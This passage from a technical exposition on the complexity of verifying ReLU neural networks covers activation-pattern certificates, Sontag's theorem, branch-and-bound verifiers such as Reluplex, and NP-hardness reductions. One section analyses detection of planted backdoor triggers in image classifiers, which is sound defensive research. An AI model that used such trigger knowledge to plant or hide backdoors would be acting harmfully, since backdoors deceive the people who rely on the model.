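which is rational and has polynomial bit length. If the slopes are equal, the pieces lie on the same line and we can merge them.

At a jump, the formulas on either side do not determine the breakpoint. For example, a function that is 0 below √2 and 1 from there on puts an irrational constant into the linear program. Other breakpoints make the problem undecidable, meaning that no program always answers it correctly. Suppose a node outputs 1 exactly when z ≥ t, its input is fixed at a rational number q, and the output 1 is forbidden. Solving REACH then means deciding whether q ≥ t. A program that could do this for every q could also compute t to any number of digits by repeatedly halving an interval, but some real numbers have digits that no program can compute.

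The proof therefore also requires breakpoints at jumps to be rational. The sign and threshold functions meet this requirement because they jump at 0.

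## Richer properties and the theorem on linear real arithmetic

The two specifications in a REACH instance are lists of inequalities that must all hold. Many useful properties contain an "or" instead. For example, a classifier misclassifies an image if any wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. For ACAS Xu, the "or" led to four REACH instances, one for each rival advisory. These can be treated as a single problem if the certificate also specifies the rival.

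### Properties with alternatives

Suppose a network scores m classes and the correct class is i. The certificate is an activation pattern a and another class j, and the checker adds yⱼ ≥ yᵢ to LP(a). Encoding j takes ⌈log₂(m − 1)⌉ bits, which is 2 bits for ACAS Xu and 10 for a classifier with 1,000 classes. The correctness proof barely changes. If an input is misclassified, some other class scores at least as high as i, so at least one certificate works. Conversely, any solution of the extended program contains a misclassified input.

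Some definitions break ties. Wurm gives a tie to the class with the smallest index, so a rival with a larger index than i must score strictly more than class i to beat it. The shared slack handles this strict inequality.

The same method works whenever the forbidden set is a union of regions defined by linear inequalities. The certificate specifies one region. There can be exponentially many regions, as long as each has a short name from which the checker can construct its inequalities.

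### Properties of two runs

Local robustness concerns the inputs near one fixed point. Global robustness requires any two nearby inputs in a region to receive the same class, so a violation is a pair of inputs. The checker builds a linear program with two copies of the network, using variables x, h, y and x′, h′, y′. The certificate contains a pattern for each copy, and a few extra constraints link the copies.

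| Property | Link between the inputs | Violation | Extra choices in the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global robustness | ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε | The two runs give different classes | The two classes |
| Monotonicity in input i | xᵢ ≤ xᵢ′, all other inputs equal | yⱼ > yⱼ′ for some output j | j |
| Equivalence of two networks | x = x′ | yⱼ ≠ yⱼ′ for some output j | j and which value is larger |
| Non-interference | Public inputs equal, secret inputs free | yⱼ ≠ yⱼ′ for some output j | j and which value is larger |

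Non-interference means the output does not depend on the secret inputs. Equivalence compares two different networks, each with its own activation pattern, instead of two copies of the same network.

The three-node network from earlier, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1/2) and y = h₃ − h₁, is not monotone in x₁:

| Run | Input | Activation pattern | y |
|---|---|---|---|
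| First copy | (1/4, 1/2) | 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Second copy | (5/8, 1/2) | 1 1 0 | −1/8 |

Raising x₁ from 1/4 to 5/8 lowers the output, so the six bits 0 0 0 1 1 0 are a certificate that the network is not monotone in x₁. It is monotone in x₂, because on every piece y either stays constant or rises at the same rate as x₂. The linear programs for x₂ therefore have no solution for any of the 64 pairs of patterns.

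Wurm shows that monotonicity, non-interference and equivalence are coNP-complete for ReLU networks. He also reduces non-interference to equivalence by making two copies of the network that share public inputs but have separate secret inputs. The original network satisfies non-interference exactly when the two copies are equivalent, so an existing equivalence checker can decide non-interference without modification.

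Wurm warns that a trained network will usually fail exact non-interference, often by a margin too small to matter. A tolerance δ is easy to add, because changing the violation condition to yⱼ > yⱼ′ + δ doesn't change the certificate.

Other properties seem to need many more copies. A network is permutation invariant if reordering its inputs never changes its output. Bollig expresses this with a formula that lists every ordering, and ten inputs have 3,628,800 of them. One ordering that changes the output is enough to violate the property, so the certificate contains only that ordering and two activation patterns.

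Distances can also produce exponentially many cases. The Manhattan distance |x₁ − x₁′| + … + |xₙ − xₙ′| exceeds δ exactly when, for some choice of signs sᵢ = ±1,

s₁(x₁ − x₁′) + … + sₙ(xₙ − xₙ′) > δ.

A wrong choice of signs can only make the left side smaller, and the right choice makes it equal to the distance. There are 2ⁿ choices, but each takes only n bits. Wurm uses this certificate when asking whether all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs lie close together. If they do, an observer of the output could roughly reconstruct the input.

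### A test case: positive-definite networks

Engineers often prove that a controlled system returns to its resting state by finding a Lyapunov function. This function is zero at rest, positive in every other state, and decreases as the system moves. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) train a ReLU network V to be a Lyapunov function and then verify it. One condition is that V is positive-definite on a bounded polytope B around the origin, meaning that V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 for every other x in B. They state as a theorem that deciding whether V meets this condition is coNP-complete.

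The theorem requires short certificates for networks that are not positive-definite. If V(0) ≠ 0, the checker can detect this by running the network once. Otherwise, some x ≠ 0 in B has V(x) ≤ 0. The checker must enforce x ≠ 0 because the origin also satisfies V(x) ≤ 0 when V(0) = 0, so it would otherwise accept a certificate against every correct function.

The condition x ≠ 0 means that some coordinate is positive or negative, which is an "or" of linear inequalities rather than a single one. The certificate therefore includes the index i of a nonzero coordinate and its sign, along with the activation pattern. The checker adds the matching inequality, xᵢ > 0 or xᵢ < 0, again with the shared slack.

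An example is V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, on the interval from −1 to 1. For the pattern 1 0, the linear program with V(x) ≤ 0 has the single solution x = 0. Adding either x > 0 or x < 0 leaves no solution. The other three patterns give the same results, so the checker correctly rejects every certificate.

The published proof omits this step. It divides the complement into "V(0) ≠ 0" and "V(x) ≤ 0 for some x ≠ 0 in B", and for the NP-completeness of the second it only cites a 1987 paper by Murty and Kabadi. That paper is about quadratic and nonlinear programming and gives no certificate for ReLU networks. Yarbrough and colleagues cite it again later for quadratic functions on polyhedra.

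The next step of the proof is the claim that an "or" of a problem in P and an NP-complete problem is NP-complete. This combination is always in NP, but it may be easy to solve. For example, "the formula is satisfiable or has at least one clause" combines an NP-complete problem with a trivial one, but the answer is yes for every formula with a clause.

The paper does contain the material for another valid certificate. The Hyperlyve software evaluates V at the vertices of the regions on which V is affine. If V(0) = 0 and V is positive at every nonzero vertex of a region, then V is positive at every nonzero point of that region, because each such point is a weighted average of the vertices with positive weight on at least one nonzero vertex. So if V(0) = 0 but V is not positive-definite, some nonzero vertex has V ≤ 0. This vertex can serve as the certificate because, by Cramer's rule, it has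 polynomial bit length.

The hardness half also holds, and a network that Wurm uses for other proofs is enough to show it. A 3-CNF formula is a conjunction of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", as in (u ∨ ¬v ∨ w). Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all clauses is NP-complete. Wurm's network M has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and works in three steps:

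1. For an input z, the literal u has the value 2(z − 1/2) and the literal ¬u has the value 2(1/2 − z), both cut off below 0 and above 1.
2. A clause has the sum of its three literal values, cut off above 1.
3. The output M is the sum of all clause values.

On inputs of 0s and 1s, M is the number of satisfied clauses. For any other input, rounding each coordinate to 0 or 1 (with 1/2 rounded down) never decreases M. If all inputs are 1/2, every literal has value 0, so M = 0.

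For a formula with m clauses, let g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)). If no assignment satisfies the formula, M never exceeds m − 1 and g is 0 everywhere. Otherwise g = 1 at every satisfying assignment. The following construction, which comes from neither paper, turns g into a candidate Lyapunov function with n inputs:

V(x) = |x₁| + … + |xₙ| − n · g(x₁ + 1/2, …, xₙ + 1/2), for −1/2 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1/2.

At the origin, the input to g is 1/2 in every coordinate, so V(0) = 0. If the formula is unsatisfiable, V is the sum of the absolute values and is positive-definite. If it is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment corresponds to a corner of the box, where V = n/2 − n = −n/2. Deciding positive-definiteness is therefore coNP-hard, and the theorem is correct despite its incorrect proof.

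### A network as a formula

All the certificates so far work by resolving every "or", which leaves a linear program to solve. This method can be stated more generally in linear real arithmetic, a logic whose formulas are built from linear inequalities with rational coefficients, using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and the quantifiers "there exists" (∃) and "for all" (∀). The variables range over the real numbers.

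A ReLU node with weighted sum z and output h corresponds to the formula

(z ≤ 0 ∧ h = 0) ∨ (z ≥ 0 ∧ h = z).

Here z abbreviates w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ + b. Bollig makes z a variable with its own quantifier, but writing out the sum avoids the quantifier and repeats each weight only three times. For the first node of the three-node network, this gives

(x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = 0) ∨ (x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 ∧ h₁ = x₁ − x₂).

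Joining the formulas for all nodes with "and" gives a quantifier-free formula G(x, h, y) that is true exactly when h and y are the values the network computes on x. The length of G is linear in the size of the network, whereas multiplying out all the "or"s would produce 2ˢ linear systems for a network with s ReLU nodes, one for each activation pattern.

With In(x) and Out(y) for the two specifications, REACH and the safety question become

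∃x ∃h ∃y (G ∧ In(x) ∧ Out(y)) and ∀x ∀h ∀y (G ∧ In(x) → ¬Out(y)).

For each input x, exactly one choice of the node values h and y makes G true. "There are node values satisfying G such that" and "for all node values satisfying G" therefore mean the same thing, so the node variables can take the same quantifier as the input.

Some properties need extra variables to keep the formula short. The condition that a Manhattan distance is at most δ takes 2ⁿ inequalities when written as a conjunction over all sign choices, so Wurm treats it separately. Bollig instead adds a variable for each |xᵢ − xᵢ′| and defines it by two cases. Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), these variables are in effect the outputs of a few more ReLU nodes.

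### The polynomial hierarchy and Sontag's theorem

The polynomial hierarchy extends NP and coNP to statements in which "there exists" and "for all" alternate. *On Equivalent Characterizations of the Polynomial Hierarchy in Abstract Models of Computation* (2025) gives several definitions. In the one closest to certificates, a problem is at level k, written ΣₖP, if it has a polynomial-time checker such that an instance is a yes-instance exactly when

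there is a w₁ such that for all w₂ there is a w₃ … such that the checker accepts the instance with w₁, …, wₖ.

The w's are strings of polynomial length. For k = 1 there is a single certificate, so Σ₁P is NP. The classes ΠₖP start with "for all" instead, and Π₁P is coNP. A typical problem in Σ₂P is whether some values of u₁, …, uₚ make a Boolean formula true for all values of v₁, …, v_q. Most researchers expect every level to contain problems that are not in the levels below.

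Sontag proved in *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985) that each level of this hierarchy corresponds to a number of quantifier blocks in linear real arithmetic. The sentences have all their quantifiers at the front, and neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind count as one block. For any fixed k, deciding sentences with k alternating blocks is complete for ΣₖP if the first block is ∃ and for ΠₖP if it is ∀.

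The result is not obvious, because quantifiers in the logic range over infinitely many real numbers, while those in the hierarchy range over finitely many strings. Ferrante and Rackoff (1975), in *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition with Order*, had shown that a sentence keeps its truth value if each quantifier ranges only over a suitable finite set of rational numbers. Their procedure may need exponential space because it allows any number of quantifier alternations. Cucker and Koiran (1994), in *Computing over the reals with addition and order*, later proved a similar equivalence between quantifying over the reals and over {0, 1} for an idealised machine that computes with real numbers.

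### The proof for one block

For k = 1, the proof is the activation pattern argument in a more general form. Let ∃x F(x) be a sentence in which F has no quantifiers, and write every equation in F as two inequalities. The certificate has one bit for each linear inequality in F, which states whether the inequality is true. The checker does two things:

1. It replaces each inequality in F with its bit and evaluates the result, which is now an expression in true and false.
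2. It tests with a linear program whether some x makes every inequality as true or false as its bit states. If t ≤ 0 is false, this means t > 0, which the shared slack covers.

If x makes F true, the truth values of the inequalities at x pass both tests. Conversely, if a certificate passes, the linear program has a solution x at which the inequalities have the stated truth values, so F(x) is true.

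In this form, the formula for one ReLU node has six inequalities: z ≤ 0, z ≥ 0, h ≤ 0, h ≥ 0, h ≤ z and h ≥ z. The general certificate therefore uses six bits per node. An activation pattern uses one, because it only selects one side of the "or", and the linear program omits the other side.

A solution can also serve as the certificate, as in the repaired 2017 proof. *Satisfiability in Łukasiewicz logic and its unbounded relative* (2026) proves that in a closely related logic of real addition, every true existential sentence has a rational solution of polynomial bit length. The bound again comes from Cramer's rule.

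Wurm's Lemma 3.2 applies Sontag's theorem to networks. If a property of a network with piecewise linear activations is a sentence with k blocks of quantifiers over inputs, then deciding it is in ΣₖP or ΠₖP, depending on the first quantifier. Wurm observes that the certificate arguments in the verification literature, in which one guesses an activation pattern and solves a linear program, are the case k = 1. The lemma requires the activations to have rational coefficients. It also requires the quantified variables to enter the network linearly, as inputs do, so it does not cover properties that quantify over unknown weights.

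| Question | Quantifiers | Upper bound from the lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a violation? | ∃ | NP |
| Are two networks equivalent? | ∀ | coNP |
| Is there a patch that forces a certain class on every image? | ∃ ∀ | Σ₂P |
| Does every allowed input have a nearby input of a different class? | ∀ ∃ | Π₂P |
| Can the network produce every possible output? | ∀ ∃ | Π₂P |

These are upper bounds, and some questions with two blocks may be easier. Wurm leaves open whether the question about nearby inputs of a different class is among the hardest in Π₂P.

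### Backdoor triggers

A backdoored network behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign, that makes the network output a particular class regardless of the rest of the image. In Wurm's definition of the detection problem, an instance consists of a network, the input coordinates that form the patch, a finite alphabet of rational values for them, an input specification and a target class. The problem is to decide whether some choice of patch values makes the network assign the target class to every allowed input that carries the patch.

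The three-node network provides a small example. Let x₂ be the patch with alphabet {0, 1}, let x₁ be any number from 0 to 1, and let the target class be "y < 1/4". The value x₂ = 1 is not a trigger, because x₁ = 1 then gives y = 1/2. The value x₂ = 0 is a trigger:

| Part of the input range, with x₂ = 0 | Activation pattern | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1/2 | 1 0 0 | −x₁ |
| 1/2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 | 1 0 1 | −1/2 |

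Neither pattern is enough to prove this on its own. The pattern 1 0 0 covers only inputs up to x₁ = 1/2, so an input above 1/2 could still escape the trigger.

An activation pattern therefore no longer suffices as a certificate. A violation lies in the single polyhedron of inputs that its pattern describes, but a trigger must work on all inputs that carry it, and these may be spread over exponentially many polyhedra. The certificate can name the trigger, but the checker must still confirm that it works on all these inputs. This is a safety question, which probably has no short certificate in general.

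The second quantifier of Σ₂P expresses the missing condition, that no attempt to refute the trigger succeeds. Let w₁ be the trigger and w₂ an attempted refutation, consisting of an activation pattern and a rival class. The checker fixes the patch to w₁, builds the linear program for w₂, and accepts if the program has no solution. The trigger works exactly when the checker accepts for every w₂. Each check takes polynomial time.

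### Why detection is among the hardest problems in Σ₂P

Wurm proves that trigger detection is Σ₂P-complete for ReLU networks. The hardness proof starts from the Σ₂P-complete problem of deciding whether some values of the variables u make a 3-CNF formula false for all values of the variables v.

The proof reuses the network M that counts satisfied clauses. For a formula with m clauses, the classifier's two scores are M and the constant m − 1/2, and the target is the class with the constant score. The inputs for u form the patch, whose alphabet is {0, 1}. If a choice of u leaves the formula unsatisfiable, M is at most m − 1 on all inputs that contain the patch, so the target class always has the higher score. If some v satisfies the formula together with u, M equals m on the input (u, v), and the other class has the higher score.

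An example is the formula (u ∨ v) ∧ (u ∨ ¬v), with each clause padded to three literals by repeating u. With u = 0, at most one of the literals v and ¬v has a positive value at any input, so M is at most 1, which is below the constant score of 3/2, and the patch value 0 is a trigger. With u = 1, both clauses are true and M = 2, so 1 is not a trigger.

The finite alphabet is essential to this reduction. If the patch could take any real value, setting u = 1/2 would give both u and ¬u the value 0, as if neither were true. Wurm's example is the formula (u ∨ ¬u ∨ u), which is true for both Boolean values, so neither 0 nor 1 is a trigger. At u = 1/2, however, M = 0, which is below the constant score of 1/2, so the network assigns the target class.

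Detection with real-valued patches is still in Σ₂P by Sontag's theorem. The algorithm must guess the values as a string of polynomial length, so whenever some patch works, one that can be written in polynomial length must work too. Whether a patch works depends only on its position relative to certain hyperplanes, so if one patch works, all patches in the same position do. There may be exponentially many hyperplanes, but each has coefficients of polynomial length, so by Cramer's rule at least one of these patches can be written in polynomial length. Whether the real-valued problem is also Σ₂P-hard is open.

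Detection methods that search for triggers by gradient descent treat the patch values as continuous. Wurm suggests this could explain why they sometimes reconstruct "triggers" that nobody planted, since the search can settle on values that no real patch can have. He supports this explanation with the one-variable formula, not with experiments on trained networks.

The completeness result also limits how much a robustness verifier can help. One can test every possible patch with a separate verification query, but a 3 × 3 patch with 256 grey values per pixel has 2⁷² settings, or about 5 × 10²¹. If polynomially many queries were always enough, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level or below. Wurm notes that existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse have the structure one would expect from this result, since they search heuristically over candidate triggers and use a test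 resembling verification within that search.

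## From one guessed pattern to a search over all patterns

The checker is given an activation pattern, but software that analyses a network has to find one. The simplest method solves LP(a) for every pattern a, which takes at most 2ᵏ linear programs for k ReLU nodes. Sälzer and Lange could therefore place REACH in P for bounded k. REACH is also in P if k grows only logarithmically with the instance length L, because k ≤ c · log₂ L gives 2ᵏ ≤ Lᶜ.

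Each additional ReLU node doubles the number of patterns to check. A verifier that solves a thousand linear programs per second takes up to 17 minutes on a network with 20 ReLU nodes and up to 35 years on one with 40. Practical verifiers therefore try to rule out many patterns with a single linear program.

### Partial patterns

A partial pattern fixes the bits of some ReLU nodes and leaves the others open. The verifier uses the exact constraints of LP(a) for the fixed nodes and a relaxation, such as the triangle described earlier, for the open ones. If the resulting linear program has no solution, no way of filling in the open bits gives a violation. With r open bits, this rules out 2ʳ patterns at once.

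Take the three-node network from earlier, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1/2) and y = h₃ − h₁, but now let only outputs of at least 5/8 be forbidden. The largest output is 1/2, so the network is safe. With all three bits open (written \*), the relaxation allows y = 3/4, which proves nothing. Splitting the third node settles the matter:

| Partial pattern | Largest y in the relaxation | Result |
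|---|---|---|
| \* \* \* | 3/4 | Split the third node |
| \* \* 0 | 0 | No violation |
| \* \* 1 | 1/2 | No violation |

Three linear programs replace the eight needed for the complete patterns. In the last row, y is h₂ − 1/2, as before, so it is at most 1/2 whether the first node is active or inactive.

The order of the splits affects how many linear programs the verifier must solve. If it splits the first node instead, both halves still contain the input (1, 1), where the relaxation allows 3/4. It must then split the third node in each half, which makes seven linear programs. Recomputing the bounds on z after each split avoids two of them, because with the first node off, z at the third node is at most 1/2 instead of 3/2, and the tighter triangle limits y to 1/2.

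*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* shows that many verifiers follow this scheme, which optimisation researchers call branch and bound. The relaxation gives an upper limit on the worst output for each partial pattern. Running the network on any allowed input gives an output it can actually produce. The verifier discards a partial pattern if its upper limit is allowed, and stops if a run produces a forbidden output. With the original threshold of 1/4, the search would end before the first split, because the relaxation's best point is (1, 1), where the network outputs 1/2. If the search discards everything, the discarded partial patterns together are evidence that no violation exists.

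A verifier can also split the input region, for example by halving a box along its longest side. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds on z, which often fix ReLU nodes without a split. This works well for networks with few inputs, but an image has thousands of coordinates, and halving the box along one of them may hardly change the bounds. Splitting ReLU nodes must also end, since no branch can contain more splits than there are nodes. Boxes can be halved forever, so the general algorithm stops when its upper and lower bounds differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

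### Repairing before splitting

Reluplex, a 2017 solver by Katz and colleagues, avoids splits where it can. It stores separate values for z and h at every ReLU node and lets them temporarily violate h = ReLU(z). It first uses the simplex method to repair the linear constraints. Then it picks a node where h ≠ ReLU(z), changes one of the two values to restore equality, and repairs any linear constraints that this breaks.

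In an example by Katz and colleagues, the network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the solver looks for an input between 0 and 1 whose output is between 1/2 and 1. It starts with every value at 0:

| Step | x | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1/2 |
| Raise y, and h₁ with it | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | h₁ ≠ ReLU(z₁) |
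| Raise z₁, and adjust x and z₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Nothing |

The solver finds the input 1/2 without first fixing whether either node is on. The pattern 1 0 appears only in the final values.

Repairs can repeat in a cycle, so Reluplex counts them. After repairing the same node five times, a limit Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, it splits that node into its on and off cases. To shorten the search, the solver also tightens the bounds on z as it goes. A node whose lower bound becomes positive is on in every remaining solution, so it needs no split. When a branch fails, the solver looks for the split that caused the contradiction. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, the solver can undo the last three at once instead of exploring their alternatives.

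### The ACAS Xu experiments of 2017

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLU nodes each. Four of their ten properties show the range of results:

| Property | Outcome | Total time | Depth of nested splits | Total splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A distant, slower intruder keeps the score for "clear of conflict" below a threshold | Holds for 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 110 hours | 47 | 1,522,384 |
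| An intruder directly ahead never leads to "clear of conflict" (one of two versions) | Holds for 42 networks | 3.5 hours | 21 | 23,940 |
| A near intruder approaching from the left leads to "strong right" | Holds for 1 network | 5.4 hours | 46 | 58,914 |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours | 69 | 116,697 |

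The times and splits in the first row exclude the timeouts. The depth is the largest number of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested. It never exceeded 69, although each network has 300 nodes to split. Katz and colleagues often saw that splitting about 10% of the nodes tightened the bounds enough to fix all the others.

The search trees were also very sparse. A full binary tree of depth 21 contains about two million splits, but the solver needed an average of only 570 for the 42 networks in the second row. Even so, it could not decide one property on a single network.

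General-purpose tools did worse than Reluplex on eight simple properties, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Of the four logic solvers, two solved two properties each and two solved none. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, those five were the ones where it could not avoid splitting.

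These figures are out of date. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* reported methods that were sometimes almost a hundred times faster than earlier ones. More recent verifiers such as α,β-CROWN still use branch and bound, but they replace most linear programs with bounds that are faster to compute, and they compute these bounds for many partial patterns at once on a graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) distribute such computations over several processors. These advances make each step faster or the tree smaller, but the worst case remains exponential.

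### One binary variable per node

A verifier can also leave the search to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be integers. In the big-M encoding from earlier, the variables δ, now restricted to 0 and 1, are the bits of the activation pattern. The solver runs branch and bound on these bits. A fixed bit gives exact constraints and an unfixed bit gives the triangle relaxation, so the solver also searches over partial patterns.

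*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) describes other uses of the same encoding. Adding an objective lets a solver compute the exact range of values a node can take. The encoding can also make a trained network part of a larger planning problem, in which the solver chooses the network's inputs along with other decisions.

If the input region is a box, a verifier can compute the encoding's constants l and u layer by layer, starting from the smallest and largest value of each input. Unbounded inputs are the problem case mentioned earlier. Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x), all inputs are allowed, and outputs of at least 2,000 are forbidden. With u = 1,000, the constraint h ≤ 1,000δ excludes every violation, so the solver would wrongly report that the network is safe. Any finite u fails in the same way if the threshold is above u. LP(a) for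 the pattern 1 contains only x ≥ 0, y = x and y ≥ 2,000. It needs no constant to switch the other case off, because the certificate already fixes which case applies.

The bound on the length of a violating input solves this problem in theory. If an unbounded instance has a violation, it has one whose coordinates all have absolute value at most B, for some number B of polynomial bit length. Adding −B ≤ xᵢ ≤ B for every input therefore keeps at least one violation if any exist, and it makes all the constants finite. In practice, this helps little because the constants are so large. For the network with the shape of ACAS Xu and 8-bit integer weights, B would be about 2⁴⁶⁶. With l = −M and u = M, the triangle allows outputs as large as M/2 at z = 0, so a relaxation with constants of this size excludes almost nothing.

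### A formula inside a network

Faster searches may keep appearing, but researchers don't expect one that runs in polynomial time on every instance, because REACH is NP-hard. Such a search would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. The proof of NP-hardness turns a 3-CNF formula into a network that has a violation exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

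An input x stands for a Boolean variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and its negation is 1 − x. For a clause with literal values a, b and c, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three literals are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output y is the sum over all m clauses. If the inputs could only be 0 or 1, the condition y = m would hold exactly at the satisfying assignments.

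But REACH allows real inputs. If every input is 1/2, the literals in each clause add up to 3/2 and every clause has the value 1, even if the formula is unsatisfiable. The input specification can't exclude these inputs, because its solutions form a convex set, and a convex set that contains 0 and 1 also contains 1/2. So the network has to test whether each input is Boolean.

According to Sälzer and Lange, the 2017 proof uses the test

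ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − (1 − ε))

for a small ε, and requires the result to be between 0 and ε. Katz and colleagues meant this to admit only inputs within ε of 0 or 1. But the result is ε at x = 0 and x = 1, falls to 0 at a distance of ε from them, and stays 0 in between. Every x from 0 to 1 therefore passes. In particular, the input with 1/2 in every coordinate passes, so the network has a "violation" for every formula, satisfiable or not.

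Sälzer and Lange replace the test with

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2, and require it to be exactly 0. This happens only at x = 0 and x = 1, so the clauses then work as intended. Katz and colleagues made a different repair in their journal version. Either one shows that REACH is NP-hard, and together with the certificate argument this makes it NP-complete.

### One hidden layer is enough

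Sälzer and Lange then combine the Boolean tests and the clauses in a single hidden layer. All inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the only output is

y = |x₁ − 1/2| + … + |xₙ − 1/2| − (p₁ + … + pₘ),

where each absolute value takes two ReLU nodes and pⱼ = ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is a penalty for the j-th clause. The output specification is y = n/2. Each absolute value is at most 1/2, and reaches 1/2 only at 0 or 1. The penalties are never negative. So y can reach n/2 only if every input is Boolean and every clause is satisfied.

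Their example formula is (X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ X₂) ∧ (¬X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃). It gives a network with 2 · 4 + 3 = 11 ReLU nodes, and y has to reach 2:

| Input | Sum of absolute values | Penalties | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The first input is a violation and also a satisfying assignment.

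The problem also remains NP-hard when each ReLU node has at most one nonzero incoming weight, provided identity nodes can still add values. The same is true when every weight and bias is either zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number, whatever those two numbers are. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on the constants 1/2 and 1 used in the reduction, which trained networks rarely contain.

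### Input dimension, width and depth

The reduction uses one input for every Boolean variable, so it does not show that a network with five inputs is hard to verify, however many ReLU nodes it has. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, by Ferlez and Shoukry, shows that verification is easier for networks with one hidden layer when the number of inputs is fixed.

In a shallow network, each ReLU node switches on or off along a hyperplane in the input space. With two inputs, the hyperplanes are lines. A new line is cut by the earlier ones into pieces, and each piece divides one region in two. In general, N hyperplanes in n dimensions create at most

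C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the N hyperplanes. For fixed n, this grows like Nⁿ/n!. Twenty nodes and two inputs give at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions, although there are 1,048,576 patterns. With 300 nodes and five inputs, the limit is about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions, against 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

A verifier also has to find the patterns that occur without trying all the others. One simple way is to add the nodes one at a time and keep a partial pattern only if some input satisfies all its sign conditions strictly. The number of partial patterns kept then never exceeds the number of regions. If the conditions instead used ≤ and ≥, a single point where 20 nodes' lines cross would fit all 1,048,576 patterns, because all 20 nodes have input zero there. The search can discard patterns that no input satisfies strictly without missing a violation,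 because every input lies inside or on the edge of some full region, and the linear program for that region includes its edges.

Ferlez and Shoukry use a known algorithm to list the regions, then solve linear programs on each one. The total time is polynomial in the number of nodes but exponential in the number of inputs, as expected given that verifying shallow networks is already NP-hard. They prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which compute a maximum of minimums of linear functions. Any ReLU network can be rewritten in this form, but they warn that a deep network may become exponentially larger.

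Depth can increase the count because a later layer can cut every region of the earlier layers again. By this reasoning, six layers of 50 nodes with five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, can create at most about 1.8 × 10³⁸ regions, which is far below 2³⁰⁰ but far above the bound for a single layer of 300 nodes. If the number of layers is also fixed, the bound is still polynomial in the width. It grows exponentially with the number of layers.

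Even one input is then enough to produce an enormous number of patterns. A layer with two ReLU nodes can compute the tent function 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 1/2), which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second. Repeating it doubles the number of linear pieces each time:

| Arrangement of 300 ReLU nodes, one input | Linear pieces |
|---|---|
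| 1 layer of 300 nodes | At most 301 |
| 150 layers of 2 nodes, each computing the tent function | 2¹⁵⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ |

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that REACH is NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four nodes per layer, if the number of layers is unlimited. Many pieces alone do not make a problem hard, because an algorithm might exploit their regularity, but this result shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can do so in general unless P = NP.

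Their reduction packs a whole assignment into one number. In base 4, the i-th digit after the point is 1 if the i-th variable is true and 3 if it is false. The assignment "true, false" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. To test whether an input is a valid code, they start from the function

F(x) = 4x − 1 for 1/4 ≤ x < 1/2, F(x) = 4x − 3 for 3/4 ≤ x ≤ 1, and F(x) = 1 otherwise.

F removes the first digit if it is 1 or 3. Otherwise it returns 1, and every later round also returns 1. For two variables, the code 7/16 goes to 3/4 and then to 0, while the invalid input 3/8 goes to 1/2 and then to 1. After n repetitions of this small block, the result is 0 exactly when the input is one of the 2ⁿ valid codes.

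F jumps at 1/4 and 3/4, but a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions. Bournez and colleagues therefore replace each jump with a steep ramp of width ε, which creates a few false zeros close to codes with too few digits. Further layers complete these codes, read the digits and count the unsatisfied clauses. The final output is 0 for some input if the formula is satisfiable, and at least 1/2 for every input if it is not. The later layers can greatly magnify small errors, so ε must be tiny. For a formula with four variables and three clauses, their expression for ε gives 2⁻⁹². The reduction still works because the bit length of ε is polynomial.

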